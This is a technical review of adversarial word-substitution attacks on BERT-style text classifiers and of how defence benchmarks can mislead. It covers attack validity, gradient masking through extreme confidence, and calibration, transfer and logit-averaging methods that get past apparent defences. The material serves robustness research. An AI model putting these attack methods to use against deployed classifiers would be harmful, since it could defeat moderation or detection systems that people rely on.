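Nobody has shown why SST-2 is so difficult. Li and colleagues suggest that long texts are harder to defend because they give the attacker more words to choose from, which fits their lower scores on IMDB. But SST-2 and SUBJ both consist of single sentences, so length is unlikely to explain the difference between them. One guess is that one or two words often decide whether a review is positive, while a sentence gives many small signs of being subjective. A model would then have fewer other clues to use when an attacker changes the key word in a review.

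The choice of model and the number of test texts matter less. Both benchmarks tested BERT, and adversarial training helped little on SST-2 with the other models too. Attacking 1,000 texts instead of the full test set adds an error of about 3 points, which is too small to explain the largest gains in 2021.

A direct comparison would test FreeLB++ with 30 steps on SST-2 against TextFooler's default settings, and TTSO on AG News under the 2021 limits. Neither benchmark includes these tests, so the two tables do not show which defence is better.

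The choice of competitors can decide the winner even when everything else is the same. Wang and colleagues propose a defence called PuRe, which finds the direction in which a text's word vectors are largest overall and removes it:

*X* ← *X* − (*Xv*)*v*ᵀ

Here *X* holds the vectors from BERT's last layer, one row per word piece, and *v* is a unit vector in that direction. The idea is that attacks exploit the few directions that dominate these vectors. PuRe also uses an attention step with no trainable weights to combine these vectors into one vector for the text.

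PuRe scored 30.4% on SST-2 under TextFooler, the best result in its paper. However, the comparison leaves out TTSO, which scored 41.6% in the January benchmark with the same model, dataset and attack. The paper cites that benchmark, and the two share a lead author. In all three papers, a method designed by the researchers themselves ranked first. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, although this doesn't make the results wrong.

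### Why do new defences still face old attacks?

Both benchmarks run their attacks with the TextAttack library. According to Wang and Lin, TextAttack contains only attacks developed before 2021, and its main alternative, OpenAttack, stops at 2020. This limited their choice of attacks.

Other recent papers follow the same pattern. The PuRe paper, for example, tests its defence against TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS with the library's default settings, and lists the lack of newer attacks as a limitation.

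In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues used even older material to test their detector, RTD-Guard. It works as follows:

1. A model that has learned to spot replaced words picks the five most suspicious words or word pieces in a text.
2. RTD-Guard hides them and runs the classifier on both versions of the text.
3. If the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes by more than about 0.3, RTD-Guard flags the text as an attack.

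RTD-Guard takes its test examples from a collection that other researchers made with TextAttack in 2022. The attacks in it are TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler, all from 2019 or 2020. With a threshold that also flagged one in ten ordinary texts, RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of TextFooler's examples on AG News. But those examples came from attacking BERT alone, so the attacker could not adapt to the detector.

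These papers are a small sample of recent work, but the 2024 defence papers by Formento and colleagues and by Raina and colleagues also relied mainly on attacks from 2018 to 2020. With a shared library, researchers don't have to rebuild each attack, and results are easier to reproduce, as the nearly identical scores for undefended BERT on SST-2 suggest. But the library's attacks, and even their default settings, become the standard test whether or not they are the strongest available. Charmer, the strong character attack from 2024, appears in neither the 2025 benchmark nor the tests of PuRe and RTD-Guard. Wang and Lin cite it in their list of known attacks but did not run it.

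## Do the test examples keep their meaning?

Every score so far rests on the assumption that an altered text should keep its original label. If a substitution changes the correct label, a classifier that changes its answer to match is right, but the test counts it as an error.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of attacks on BERT that keep a review's meaning and attacks that change it. One attack changed "film" to "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's answer went from negative to positive. The review is still negative, so BERT made a real mistake. Another attack, TextFooler, changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" in a positive review, and BERT's answer went from positive to negative. Many readers would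 also call the changed review negative, but the attack still counts as a success.

Keeping the meaning and keeping the label are different requirements. A substitution might change the score in a football report, but the correct topic label would still be sport. Morris and colleagues point out that changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but could change the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. A fair accuracy score only needs the label to stay correct. Most human studies test whether the meaning is kept, so their results don't directly show how many labels are wrong.

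### What readers think of the altered texts

When Jin and colleagues introduced the TextFooler attack, they asked people to compare altered texts with the originals. A "similar" pair scored 1, an "ambiguous" pair 0.5 and a "dissimilar" pair 0. The averages were 0.91 for 100 film reviews and 0.86 for 100 SNLI sentence pairs, which suggests that the attack rarely changes a text's meaning much.

Morris and colleagues argued against asking people whether the two texts are similar, because texts that differ by a few words can look similar even when their meanings differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers considered acceptable.

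Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people individual substitutions with a few words of context. On a seven-point scale, only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning survives). The figures were 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every substitution in a successful attack is acceptable:

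P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ *p*(*i*) · *v*ⁱ

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that change *i* words, and *v* is the share of single substitutions that people accept. If *v* is 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and an attack that changes three has a 1.4% chance. The estimated share of valid attacks was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so the paper claims that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

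The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, because several changes together probably confuse a reader more than each does alone. But assuming independence could also make the estimate too low. If 24% of texts had good synonyms for every word and the rest had none, 24% of attacks would be valid no matter how many words they changed.

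Raman and colleagues came closer to measuring whether altered texts keep their original labels. They gave machine learning graduate students 250 BoolQ questions with their passages. TextFooler had altered 167 of them, fooling an adversarially trained MVP model, and the other 83 were unaltered. The students flagged 29% of the altered texts as manipulated, compared with 6% of the unaltered ones. Their accuracy was 74% on altered texts and 85% on unaltered ones, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%.

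These figures allow a rough estimate of how many right answers changed. Let *f* be the share of altered texts whose right answer flipped, and suppose the students were otherwise as accurate as on unaltered texts. Then

0.85(1 − *f*) + 0.15*f* = 0.74

which gives *f* ≈ 0.16, or about one altered text in six. If some of the texts were merely harder to read, the share is lower. The margin of error on the 11-point fall is about 10 points, so the estimate is very uncertain, but it is still far below 96%. The two studies asked different questions, and Raman and colleagues let TextFooler change at most 10% of the words.

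A text can also keep its label and still look suspicious. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 texts, including examples from nine attacks. Participants identified 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered. Their suspicion matters when a person reads the text before anyone acts on the classifier's answer, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer.

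### Why similarity checks miss bad substitutes

Attacks check their substitute words, but the checks are weak. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined each stage using attacks on AG News.

The first problem is how attacks choose candidate replacements. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by sense, without checking which sense the text uses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a fair replacement for "recommend", but "urge" is a synonym for a different sense of the word. Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS made, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one.

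TextFooler's embeddings did worse. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, while 27.22 were neither synonyms in any sense, nor antonyms, nor other forms of the word. These figures probably overstate the problem, since a word can be an acceptable replacement without being a synonym in WordNet, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge these words.

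The attack then has to filter out the bad candidates, usually with three checks:

- **Word similarity.** The cosine between word embeddings separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly. It is poor at separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones, scoring 0.627 on a measure where Chiang and Lee put guessing at 0.5 and perfection at 1.
- **Sentence similarity.** The Universal Sentence Encoder gives nearly the same score whether the new words are synonyms or antonyms. Even after replacing words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set the limit around 0.85 or lower.
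- **Grammar.** Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found an average of 0.97 errors.

The sentence check fails because two sentences that share most of their words get similar vectors. "This film is good" and "This film is bad" differ by one word, but that word determines the correct sentiment label.

### How AdvGLUE filtered its examples

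Another solution is to have people check the examples first. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021; not the group that proposed PuRe) did this in *Adversarial GLUE*, which introduced AdvGLUE, the fixed test set in the few-shot comparison. AdvGLUE has 4,978 test items for five GLUE tasks: SST-2, MNLI, RTE, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing).

The items come from 14 sources. Five are attacks that change words: TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, a version of PSO, and a white-box attack that combines several kinds of change. Another five change sentences by rephrasing them or adding distractions such as "and true is true". The other four are collections of test items that people wrote or built from templates.

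For the word attacks, Wang and colleagues generated examples against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an example only if it also fooled the other two models and changed no more than 15% of the words. Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining example, and at least four had to choose its original label for it to be kept.

The paper's appendix supports a much weaker claim than its summary, which says that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The table shows what happened to the successful word-level examples, averaged over the five attacks.

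| Outcome | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool the other models | 61.5% | 41.4% | 56.0% | 63.6% | 50.7% |
| Changed too many words | 16.0% | 39.4% | 21.4% | 18.6% | 34.0% |
| Too few annotators agreed | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.1% | 9.2% | 5.7% |
| Annotators chose another label | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Kept | 10.4% | 5.6% | 9.5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

Software removed most of the examples before any annotator saw them. An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid, so the first row doesn't measure whether examples kept their meaning. Annotators rejected only 10% to 14% of the total.

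Annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw, depending on the task. That is still high, but some of it reflects ordinary disagreement. On unaltered MNLI pairs, the average annotator was right 80.4% of the time. If annotators err independently, at least four out of five would be right on only about 75% of unaltered pairs, so the rule would reject about a quarter of those too. The transfer filter may also have raised the share of invalid examples, because if the right answer has changed, every good model's answer should change too, and the example will look like one that transfers well.

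Human annotators rejected misspellings far less often than synonyms. On SST-2, they rejected 22% of the TextBugger examples that reached them and 63% of the TextFooler examples. On MNLI, the figures were 35% and 78%. The comparison is fairly direct because AdvGLUE used only TextBugger's character edits, and the result is another reason to include character attacks in a test.

### Robustly trained models on AdvGLUE

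The table gives average scores on the original GLUE tasks and on AdvGLUE. All the models are the large versions. SMART, like FreeLB and InfoBERT, trains with perturbed embeddings.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.7 | 30.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.3 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.1 | 46.0 |
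| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

The best defence added 3.5 points to RoBERTa's score, while switching to undefended DeBERTa added nearly 11. InfoBERT scored below the model it was meant to protect. There is little reason to suspect that the test was unfair to InfoBERT, since it shares a lead author with AdvGLUE and the researchers reported the best of several InfoBERT runs. The absolute scores are low partly because Wang and colleagues selected word-level examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa.

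FreeLB's results vary widely by type of example, which its average doesn't show. It scored lower than undefended RoBERTa on four of the five kinds of word-level change, including synonyms (52.0% against 56.5%) and typos (53.2% against 57.2%). It made up the difference on other examples, scoring 66.9% against RoBERTa's 37.8% on one set of template-based items. One such item reads "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." These items are new texts that test whether a model understands time and negation, not altered versions of existing texts, so a good score on them isn't evidence that a defence resists attack.

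### Which way does each error push the score?

Suppose a classifier gets 90 out of 100 texts right, and an attack with loose limits flips 50 of those answers. The measured accuracy under attack is 40%. Now suppose human readers find that the attack's edits changed the right answer in 20 of the 50. The attack caused only 30 real mistakes, so the accuracy should be 60%.

A researcher then tightens the similarity limits. The new limits block all 20 invalid examples, but they also block 20 of the 30 valid ones:

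| Limits on the attack | Answers flipped | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50 | 40% |
| Exactly right | 30 | 60% |
| Too strict | 10 | 80% |

Counting invalid examples makes the model look weaker than it is, while overly strict limits make it look stronger. The 60% figure is correct only if the 20 texts with invalid examples have no valid ones. An attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes, so it may have stopped at an invalid example even though a valid one existed. Discarding invalid examples afterwards therefore gives an upper limit on accuracy. Rejecting them during the search is better because the attack can then continue.

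Morris and colleagues applied stricter limits to TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words to 0.9, from 0.5 in the version they started with and 0.7 in the attack's original description. They also set the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98 and used LanguageTool to check grammar. On MR, the average rating for preserving meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. On Yelp, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. They concluded that models are fairly robust to the synonym attacks of the time if the attacks have to preserve meaning and grammar.

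The new limits are probably too strict. Hauser and colleagues found that they exclude many substitutions that people accept. Chiang and Lee showed that a word's other forms tend to score as more similar to it than its true synonyms do, so a high similarity limit keeps swaps such as "film" to "films" and discards many real synonyms. On MR, removing the word-similarity limit alone raised the attack's success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. The share of MR reviews with a valid adversarial example could lie anywhere in a wide range, and the low success rate doesn't show that BERT is safe.

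The default settings in Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark are much looser than the limits that Morris and colleagues chose, so undefended BERT's score of 6.6% on SST-2 is probably too low. A benchmark with tighter limits may give scores that are too low or too high, depending on how many bad substitutes it admits and how many good ones it excludes.

### Can invalid examples change the ranking of defences?

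Invalid examples may distort the ranking of defences, because they may not lower every model's score by the same amount. Some defences may teach a model to ignore changes that should alter its prediction. For example, adversarial data augmentation gives each altered text the label of the original, so a model might learn that "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" is praise. It would then score well on other invalid examples from the same attack.

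The classifier in the example above scored 40% but deserved 60%. A second classifier also gets 90 texts right before the attack, and the attack flips 40 of those answers, all with valid examples. When the label really changes, this classifier always keeps its old answer. Its measured and deserved scores are both 50%, so the loose test ranks it above the first classifier, although a perfect test would rank it below.

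Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with random word substitutions, favouring words less similar to the originals, and kept the original labels. The TextFooler attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no change in clean accuracy. They estimate that most of the attacks the defence prevented would have changed the text's meaning. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from keeping labels that are no longer right, especially on Yelp, where one adjective can decide whether a review is positive.

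Loose limits can change the ranking of attacks. The TextFooler paper reported that its attack had a higher success rate than an older one that used a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic algorithm did slightly better on MR. Its success rate was 95.0% to TextFooler's 91.1% with TextFooler's limits, and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones. TextFooler's reported advantage in success rate had come from accepting worse substitutes, although the genetic algorithm did need over 40 times as many queries.

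For defences, the evidence is only suggestive. InfoBERT scored 47.6% on AdvGLUE's SST-2 examples, compared with 58.5% for undefended RoBERTa. When Raman and colleagues ran live TextFooler attacks on SST-2 without human checking, InfoBERT led by 43.6% to 40.2%. But AdvGLUE tested a larger RoBERTa, mixed several kinds of change and gave every model the same examples, and any of these differences could have reversed the order. To isolate the effect of validity, researchers would need to attack the same defended models twice, once with human-checked substitutes and once without.

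## How can a model look robust when it is not?

Masking makes a classifier look more robust than it is, the opposite of the usual effect of invalid examples. Adversarial examples still exist, but the model's outputs give an attack too little guidance to find them.

TextFooler and similar attacks use small changes in the model's probabilities to rank the words and to choose among swaps that don't flip the label. Neither step works if the probabilities hardly move.

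### Why extreme confidence stops an attack

Suppose a review has logits of 2 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and a synonym swap lowers the 2 to 1.5. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.881 to 0.818, so the attack can detect that the swap helped. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.1 makes them 20 and 0 before the swap and 15 and 0 after it, and the probability then falls by only about 0.0000003. The temperature doesn't change the predicted label, and the swap still brings the model just as close to an error.

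If *g* is the gap between the two logits and *T* is the temperature, the probability *p* of the correct class changes with the gap at a rate of

d*p*/d*g* = *p*(1 − *p*) / *T*

For a gap of 2, this rate is 0.105 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.00000002 at 0.1. The rate is also tiny at very high temperatures. At one million, *p* is almost exactly 0.5 and the rate is 0.00000025. An attack that uses gradients of the probability has the same problem, because this rate is a factor in the gradient.

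If TextFooler could measure tiny changes in probability exactly, it would make the same choices at any temperature, because with two classes the temperature never alters which of two swaps lowers the probability more. But most models use 32-bit arithmetic, in which the numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. If a swap changes the logits from (3, 0) to (2.5, 0) at a temperature of 0.1, the probability rounds to exactly 1 both before and after, so the swap seems to have done nothing. The attack can still succeed if a single swap flips the label, but it can't build up an error over several words.

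Raina and colleagues measured this effect by comparing TextFooler's word rankings for an ordinary model and for the same model at a very low temperature. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They describe the attack's signal as noisy. Since the task had only two classes, rounding probably explains most of the disagreement.

### Raising confidence without changing any answers

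The main experiment used DeBERTa models fine-tuned on Rotten Tomatoes. Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature after training, which did not change any predictions. Any text that fools the original model also fools the altered one, so the two are equally robust.

Under attack, however, the model looked more robust. Its average confidence on clean texts rose from 97.1% to 99.98%, and its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler, from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, but only from 31.4% to 37.7% under BAE. PGD adversarial training, which does change the model, reached only 19.9% under TextFooler, so anyone choosing between the two by their scores would pick the defence that offers no protection.

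The size of the effect depends on the dataset. On AG News, lowering the temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. On a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, accuracy rose only from 5.8% to 16.6%.

### Training can have the same effect

Developers are unlikely to lower the temperature deliberately and present it as a defence, but some training methods make a model extremely confident as a side effect. Raina and colleagues noticed this with DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training adapted from work on images. It finds several harmful perturbations for each text and looks for a weight update that reduces the loss on all of them. With DDi-AT, accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5% and average confidence was 99.97%.

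They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient for the model's weights to length 1 before every update. (PGD also normalises the gradient for the perturbation, but this has no such effect.) When they removed this step from DDi-AT, average confidence fell to 97.0%. With gradient clipping, which shrinks a gradient only when it exceeds a set length, average confidence was 97.2%.

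A likely reason is that gradients normally shrink as the model learns to classify its training texts correctly. Normalisation scales these small gradients back up, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. Adding normalisation to ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial training, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%. Adding it to PGD raised accuracy from 19.9% to 58.0%.

### Undoing the temperature

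The tester can fix this by rescaling the logits before running the attack. If the defended model gives logits of 20 and 0, the tester divides them by 10 and runs the attack on 2 and 0. The tester then tries the resulting texts on the defended model without rescaling. Rescaling never changes the predicted class, so any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the unscaled one.

Raina and colleagues chose the new temperature in two ways. The first, calibration, picks the temperature that minimises the average of −log *p* over a set of labelled texts, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes, so an overconfident model gets a temperature above 1. The second, temperature search, runs DeepWordBug on validation texts at a series of temperatures, narrowing the search to the one that gives the lowest accuracy. The tester then uses that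 temperature for every attack.

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes. A dash means that the paper gives no result.

| Model | Average confidence | No correction | After calibration | After temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% | – |
| Undefended, very low temperature | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Undefended, very high temperature | 50.00% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 17.8% |
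| Undefended, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% | – |
| PGD | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% | – |
| PGD, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% | – |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 18.9% |

Calibration removed almost all of the large gains. The gain from adding gradient normalisation to the undefended model fell from 29 points to 1, and DDi-AT's gain fell from 39 points to about 1. PGD with normalisation scored slightly lower than PGD without it. Normalised ASCC also fell, from 54.3% to 15.1%, but its calibrated scores match those of ordinary ASCC to two decimal places under all four attacks. Separately trained models would hardly ever agree that closely, so the paper may have reused the earlier figures.

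Calibration did not work on the model with the very high temperature. Its average confidence was still 50.00% afterwards, which shows that the procedure had failed to find a suitable temperature. A tester should therefore check the model's confidence after calibrating it. More flexible corrections can make a model look even more robust than it is. Platt scaling, which fits more parameters than a single temperature, raised this model's accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0% to 70.3%.

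The small gains from ordinary adversarial training remained after calibration. Without gradient normalisation, calibration changed the TextFooler scores of PGD, FreeLB and ASCC by less than a tenth of a point. Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, which won the 2021 benchmark, so its much larger gains still need this check.

Masking can also reverse a ranking. DDi-AT searches for each perturbation in several steps, and the table shows accuracy under PWWS for different numbers of steps. The undefended model's accuracy was 20.4%.

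| Search steps in DDi-AT | No correction | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 31.1% |
| 7 | 40.1% | 31.2% |

The version that looked strongest was the weakest after calibration. The uncorrected scores varied by 10 points or more between some training runs. Based on the calibrated scores, longer searches appear to have given real protection, which the uncorrected scores did not show.

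Calibration needs the model's logits and some labelled texts. Developers testing their own models have both, but an outside attacker may not. If a service returns probabilities with enough digits, the attacker can recover the gap between two logits as *T* · log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and not knowing *T* affects only the scale. If the service rounds to "100%", the attacker needs another method, such as a transfer attack. Temperature search requires many similar queries, which a service might detect and block. Calibration is harder to detect because it only requires outputs for ordinary texts.

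### Does training at a high temperature help?

Raina and colleagues proposed a defence called training-time temperature scaling, under which a model's logits must be further apart to reach a low loss. This is meant to make the classes harder to confuse in a way that an attacker can't undo by rescaling.

Larger logits alone can't protect a model against swaps. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and a swap reduces the lead by 1. If training multiplies every logit by 100, the lead becomes 300 and the swap reduces it by 100, so three such swaps still remove it. To protect the model, training must increase the lead relative to the effect of a swap. Raina and colleagues also suggest that high temperatures may flatten the loss landscape, so that small changes to the model's weights affect the loss less. Research on images has linked flatter loss landscapes to robustness, but Raina and colleagues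 leave a full explanation to later work.

Some of the defence's gain remains after calibration, which is evidence that it works. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under TextFooler was 56.6% before calibration and 26.8% after it. The comparable model trained at a temperature of 1 scored 18.8% after calibration. The calibrated gain was therefore 8 points, about a fifth of the apparent gain of 38. The calibrated gains were 10 points under PWWS, 14 under DeepWordBug and 3 under BAE, and clean accuracy fell by 1 point.

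High-temperature training also combined well with other defences. It raised PGD's calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 17.7% to 24.6% and added 5 points to a model trained on DeepWordBug's examples. That model did slightly worse against DeepWordBug itself, so the gain was against attacks it had not trained on.

Results on other datasets were less consistent. The table gives calibrated accuracy under TextFooler for DeBERTa at different training temperatures. The CoLA dataset tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical.

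| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 | Temperature 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.8% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| CoLA | 5.4% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| QNLI | 20.7% | 18.9% | 23.0% |
| MRPC | 38.8% | 43.9% | 35.6% |
| Tweets (emotions) | 6.5% | 6.4%* | 7.6% |
| AG News | 29.5% | 23.5%* | – |

\* Temperature 20.

Several of these changes are no larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 4 to 6 points on MRPC. On AG News, the defence made the model less robust, but when Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of the AG News texts, a temperature of 20 raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. The method may help most when training data are limited, though QNLI doesn't fit this pattern well, because it has over 100,000 training texts and still showed a small gain at a temperature of 100. The defence probably does improve robustness on some datasets, but the benefit is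 modest and a developer has to test for it.

### Did the winner of the 2025 benchmark get the same check?

Training-time temperature scaling came out far ahead in Wang and Lin's benchmark. They trained at a temperature of 10 and attributed the result to better-calibrated confidence, but removing the temperature afterwards makes the model overconfident. A logit gap of 29 gives a probability of 0.95 during training, but at a temperature of 1 the probability rounds to exactly 1. A swap could cut the gap by almost a third, to 20, and the probability would still round to 1.

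If the model kept its temperature of 10 during the attacks, it would report 0.95 and the attack could proceed normally. The paper does not state which temperature the attacked models used, or whether anyone recalibrated them first, so it is unknown how much of the result is masking. Wang and Lin have released their code, which may settle the question.

The scores are concerning. The MR film reviews in the benchmark are the same dataset as Rotten Tomatoes, so the two studies can be compared. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, with the defended models trained at a temperature of 10. The figures from Raina and colleagues are after calibration.

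| Model | Wang and Lin, undefended | Wang and Lin, defended | Raina and colleagues, undefended | Raina and colleagues, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9% | 35.3% | 21.0% | 25.9% |
| RoBERTa | 6.8% | 42.4% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| DeBERTa | 9.9% | 47.8% | 18.8% | 23.2% |

The gains are 31 to 38 points in the benchmark and 4 to 5 points after calibration. The benchmark's gains are much closer to the 38 points that Raina and colleagues measured before calibrating their model trained at 200. But the two studies' undefended scores also differ a great deal, even though both report using the attack library's default settings. Something else about the tests must have differed, and it could account for part of the gap.

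The number of queries an attack makes can also hint that a model only looks robust. With RoBERTa on SST-2, adversarial label smoothing scored 52.5% under TextBugger and temperature scaling scored a similar 56.8%, but TextBugger averaged 49 queries against the first and 102 against the second. An attack that has lost its guidance would try words in a nearly random order and need more queries to find a useful one. A truly robust model could also force a longer search, so this evidence is only suggestive.

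The much smaller gains on SciTail don't rule out masking, because lowering the temperature also had very different effects on AG News and the emotion tweets. Label smoothing is less suspect because it penalises very large gaps between logits, which should keep the probabilities in a range where an attack can measure changes. The 35-point gain from temperature scaling on SST-2 should not count as evidence of robustness until someone repeats the benchmark with calibrated models.

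### Could masking explain the results for prompts?

Raina and colleagues tested no prompt-based models, so it is also unknown how much of MVP's advantage would remain after calibration. In Raman and colleagues' tests, MVP training made four times as many weight updates as standard fine-tuning in each pass over the data. The extra updates could have pushed the model's logits further apart and made it more confident.

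The misspelling results suggest that masking is not the whole explanation. The original one-edit version of Pruthi and colleagues' attack tries every allowed edit and uses only the predicted label, so it doesn't need the probabilities to guide it. If Raman and colleagues used that version, overconfidence can't easily explain MVP's gains of 5 to 9 points against it with RoBERTa. Their limit of 300 queries complicates this a little, because the order of the edits then matters.

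A direct test would be fairly easy. A researcher could compare the average confidence of the MVP and standard BoolQ models that Raman and colleagues released, then calibrate both and run TextFooler again.

### Voting among altered copies

SAFER and RanMASK, the two certified defences in the 2021 benchmark, classify many randomly altered copies of each text. SAFER replaces words with synonyms, and RanMASK hides words. An adversarial example often depends on a particular combination of words, which random changes may break up. Both use the predictions across the copies to prove that no change within a stated set can alter the answer.

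The defender can combine the copies by averaging their logits or by letting each copy vote for a class. With voting, the share of votes for a class replaces its probability. Li and colleagues tested both on AG News with BERT. Without a defence, BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler. The number after RanMASK is the share of words it hides.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler, averaged logits | TextFooler, voting |
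|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Replacing averaged logits with voting raised SAFER's score by 47 points, without changing how the model was trained or how it altered the copies. Giving SAFER the attacker's synonym list while still averaging logits raised its score only to 46.6%. With voting, SAFER would have scored well above FreeLB++ under TextFooler in the 2021 benchmark.

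Voting can hide partial progress that an attack would otherwise build on. Suppose the correct class leads by 4, 3 and 2 in three copies, and each of two synonym swaps lowers every lead by 1.8. After the first swap, the leads are 2.2, 1.2 and 0.2. The average lead has fallen from 3 to 1.2, so an attack on averaged logits keeps the swap. The vote is still 3–0, so an attack on the voting version discards the swap and never tries the two together. Both swaps together would reduce the leads to 0.4, −0.6 and −1.6, making the answer wrong under either method.

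The results for RanMASK fit this explanation. An average AG News text has 44 words, so hiding 5% removes about two of them. The copies are nearly identical and usually get the same label, and voting adds 47 points. Hiding 90% leaves only four or five words in each copy, so the labels differ more often and the vote shares change more easily. Voting then adds just 10 points.

Unlike lowering the temperature, voting can change the model's answers. If the right class leads by 1, 1 and −5 in three copies, averaging picks the wrong class, but voting picks the right one by 2–1. Voting therefore protects against a swap that causes a huge error in a few copies. Some of the 47 points could be real, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

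Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way voting hampers attacks that rely on scores. They still believe voting would greatly improve a model's defence, because it forces an attacker to work from predicted labels alone. That is a real obstacle for someone who can only query the finished service. But a developer could create much the same obstacle by having an ordinary BERT classifier return only its label, which takes one classification per text instead of 100. To show that voting adds protection of its own, a test would have to compare it with that simpler option under the same label-only attack.

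An attacker who has the model can also get around this obstacle by making altered copies of the input, averaging their logits and searching with those averages, whatever the public service returns. Li and colleagues recommend evaluating this kind of defence with averaged logits, because there was no effective attack on voting in the literature at the time. This may understate the protection from voting, but it keeps researchers from mistaking withheld information for robustness.

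## Which attacks must a defence face before its score can be trusted?

A tester who suspects masking can use a transfer attack, which means making adversarial examples on a different model and trying them on the defended one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this because examples that fool one model often fool another with a different design and different training data. The defended model can therefore fail on these examples even when masking hides its weak points. But using only transfer attacks is also a mistake, because they don't search for weak points that only the defended model has.

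The table shows how each mistake could mislead a tester comparing two defences. The numbers are invented, and each one is a model's accuracy on the altered texts.

| Source of the altered texts | Undefended model | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on the undefended model | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| An attack on the defended model itself | – | 12% | 70% |

A tester who reused adversarial examples made against the undefended model would choose A, and one who attacked each defended model directly would choose B. Both defences are weak. A has weak points in new places, which the reused examples miss, and the direct attack fails to find B's. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, so the lower of each defence's two scores is the tighter limit. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 12% for A and 15% for B.

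### A new random seed can look like a defence

Si and colleagues showed that a fixed test set can be badly misleading. They attacked a fine-tuned BERT and kept the altered texts as a test set. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, with no added defence but a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Clean accuracy on SST-2 hardly changed, going from 92.0% to 91.1%.

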